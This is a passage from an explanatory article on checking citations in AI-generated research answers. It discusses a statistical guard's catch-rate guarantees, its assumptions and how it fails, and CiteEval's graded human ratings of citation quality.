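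The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new citation and matters most when few citations are labelled. In Goo and colleagues' tests with 25 labelled citations and a 90% target, a threshold set without the "+ 1" caught 85% of new unsupported citations, while one set with it caught 92%.

The guarantee covers only the share of bad citations that the guard catches, averaged over many possible sets of labelled citations. With a particular set, the share can fall below 90%. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many good citations the guard flags. A guard that flags everything would catch every bad citation, but someone would still have to check the whole report by hand.

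The proof requires the new citation to be the same sort as the labelled ones, a condition called *exchangeability*. Formally, reordering the 100 citations must not change the probability of their scores. The condition can fail when the AI system, the subject or the type of error changes.

In Goo and colleagues' own test, the guard caught only 37% of the bad citations to on-topic passages when its threshold had been set with unrelated ones. Raising the threshold from 0.42 to 0.83 restored the catch rate to 90%, but the guard then flagged about 46% of the citations in the AI-written answers, up from 3–6% for the two research systems. If 5% of 2,000 citations are unsupported, reviewers would have to check about 920 citations to find 90 bad ones.

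Goo and colleagues recommend labelling about 200 flagged citations from the system being checked and using them to set a new threshold. Using only flagged citations seems risky because it leaves out the highest-scoring bad citations, which the checker approved, so the new threshold could be too low. A random sample avoids this problem but takes far more work. If 5% of citations are unsupported, someone would have to label about 1,980 to find 99 bad ones.

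The guard also inherits errors in the human labels, and the earlier rechecks of benchmarks found many. *DeepFact* (2026) attributes most of its checker's remaining disagreements with other datasets to differences in how people labelled the claims. The most harmful errors for the guard are bad citations that people mistook for good ones. The checker would probably have given these high scores too. Because they are missing from the citations labelled bad, the threshold is too low, and the guard will tend to miss the same kind of citation that the human raters missed. The 90% then applies only to citations that such raters would reject.

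Before flagging a citation, the guard tries to repair it by searching the other passages for the one whose wording best matches the claim. If the checker accepts that passage, the guard moves the citation there. In one answer, the claim that certain attacks "are used to identify sensitive information leakage" cited a passage that only described training on sensitive data. The guard moved the citation to a passage about how machine-learning models leak information. For most of the bad citations in the AI-written answers, though, none of the passages supported the claim. When the guard tries to repair these, the checker may wrongly accept the new passage because its wording is similar to the claim.

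### What a yes/no verdict leaves out

The guard and PwC's audit both treat each citation as either good or bad. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that this is a poor measure of citation quality, even when every verdict on support is correct.

A source can support a claim and still be a bad choice. In one of their examples, an answer about Newton's first law cites the script of a science-fiction film that explains inertia correctly. The citation would pass a support check, although a physics book would be much better evidence. A source that supports only half of a sentence may fail the check even if it is the best one available. It is still more useful to a reader than no citation.

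Some sentences also don't need a source. These include sentences that repeat the user's question and conclusions drawn from earlier sentences in the answer, such as the number of calories in an Oreo without its filling. Xu and colleagues found that about 13% of statements were of these kinds or came from the model's general knowledge. PwC's software would have attached the next citation in the passage to many such sentences, and its judge would then have marked them as unsupported.

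Xu and colleagues had people rate the citations in 1,200 answers by four models from 2024. Three people judged each answer independently. They saw all the passages that the model had received, including those it hadn't cited, and went through three steps:

1. They decided whether each statement came from the passages and so needed a citation.
2. They marked how to improve its citations, for example by deleting a misleading one or adding a more credible source.
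3. They rated the statement's citations from 1 to 5.

About 62% of the statements got the top rating and 10% the lowest. The other 28% fell in between, and in a yes/no check raters would have had to call each of them good or bad. Agreement was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. The suggested edits probably helped, since raters had to identify a problem before choosing a number.

An automatic version of this procedure, based on GPT-4o, correlated at 0.73 with people's ratings of single statements. The best support-based measure, also using GPT-4o, reached 0.61. But the raters followed CiteEval's guidelines, which count redundant citations and unreliable sources as faults, so a measure built on the same guidelines was bound to have an advantage. The result shows that a model can apply these guidelines fairly well, but not that readers would prefer them.

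Ratings from 1 to 5 are also ambiguous, because a 3 could mean that the source covers half of the sentence, or that it covers everything but is unreliable. A reader would respond differently to each. The list of edits preserves that difference, which an average score hides. People who use a commercial search engine usually see only the sources it cites, so they can't tell whether it left out a better one.

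CiteEval covers more aspects of citation quality than most tests do, but it compares only the passages the system retrieved. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey published after both PwC's audit and Goo and colleagues' study, reports that no benchmark yet checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.
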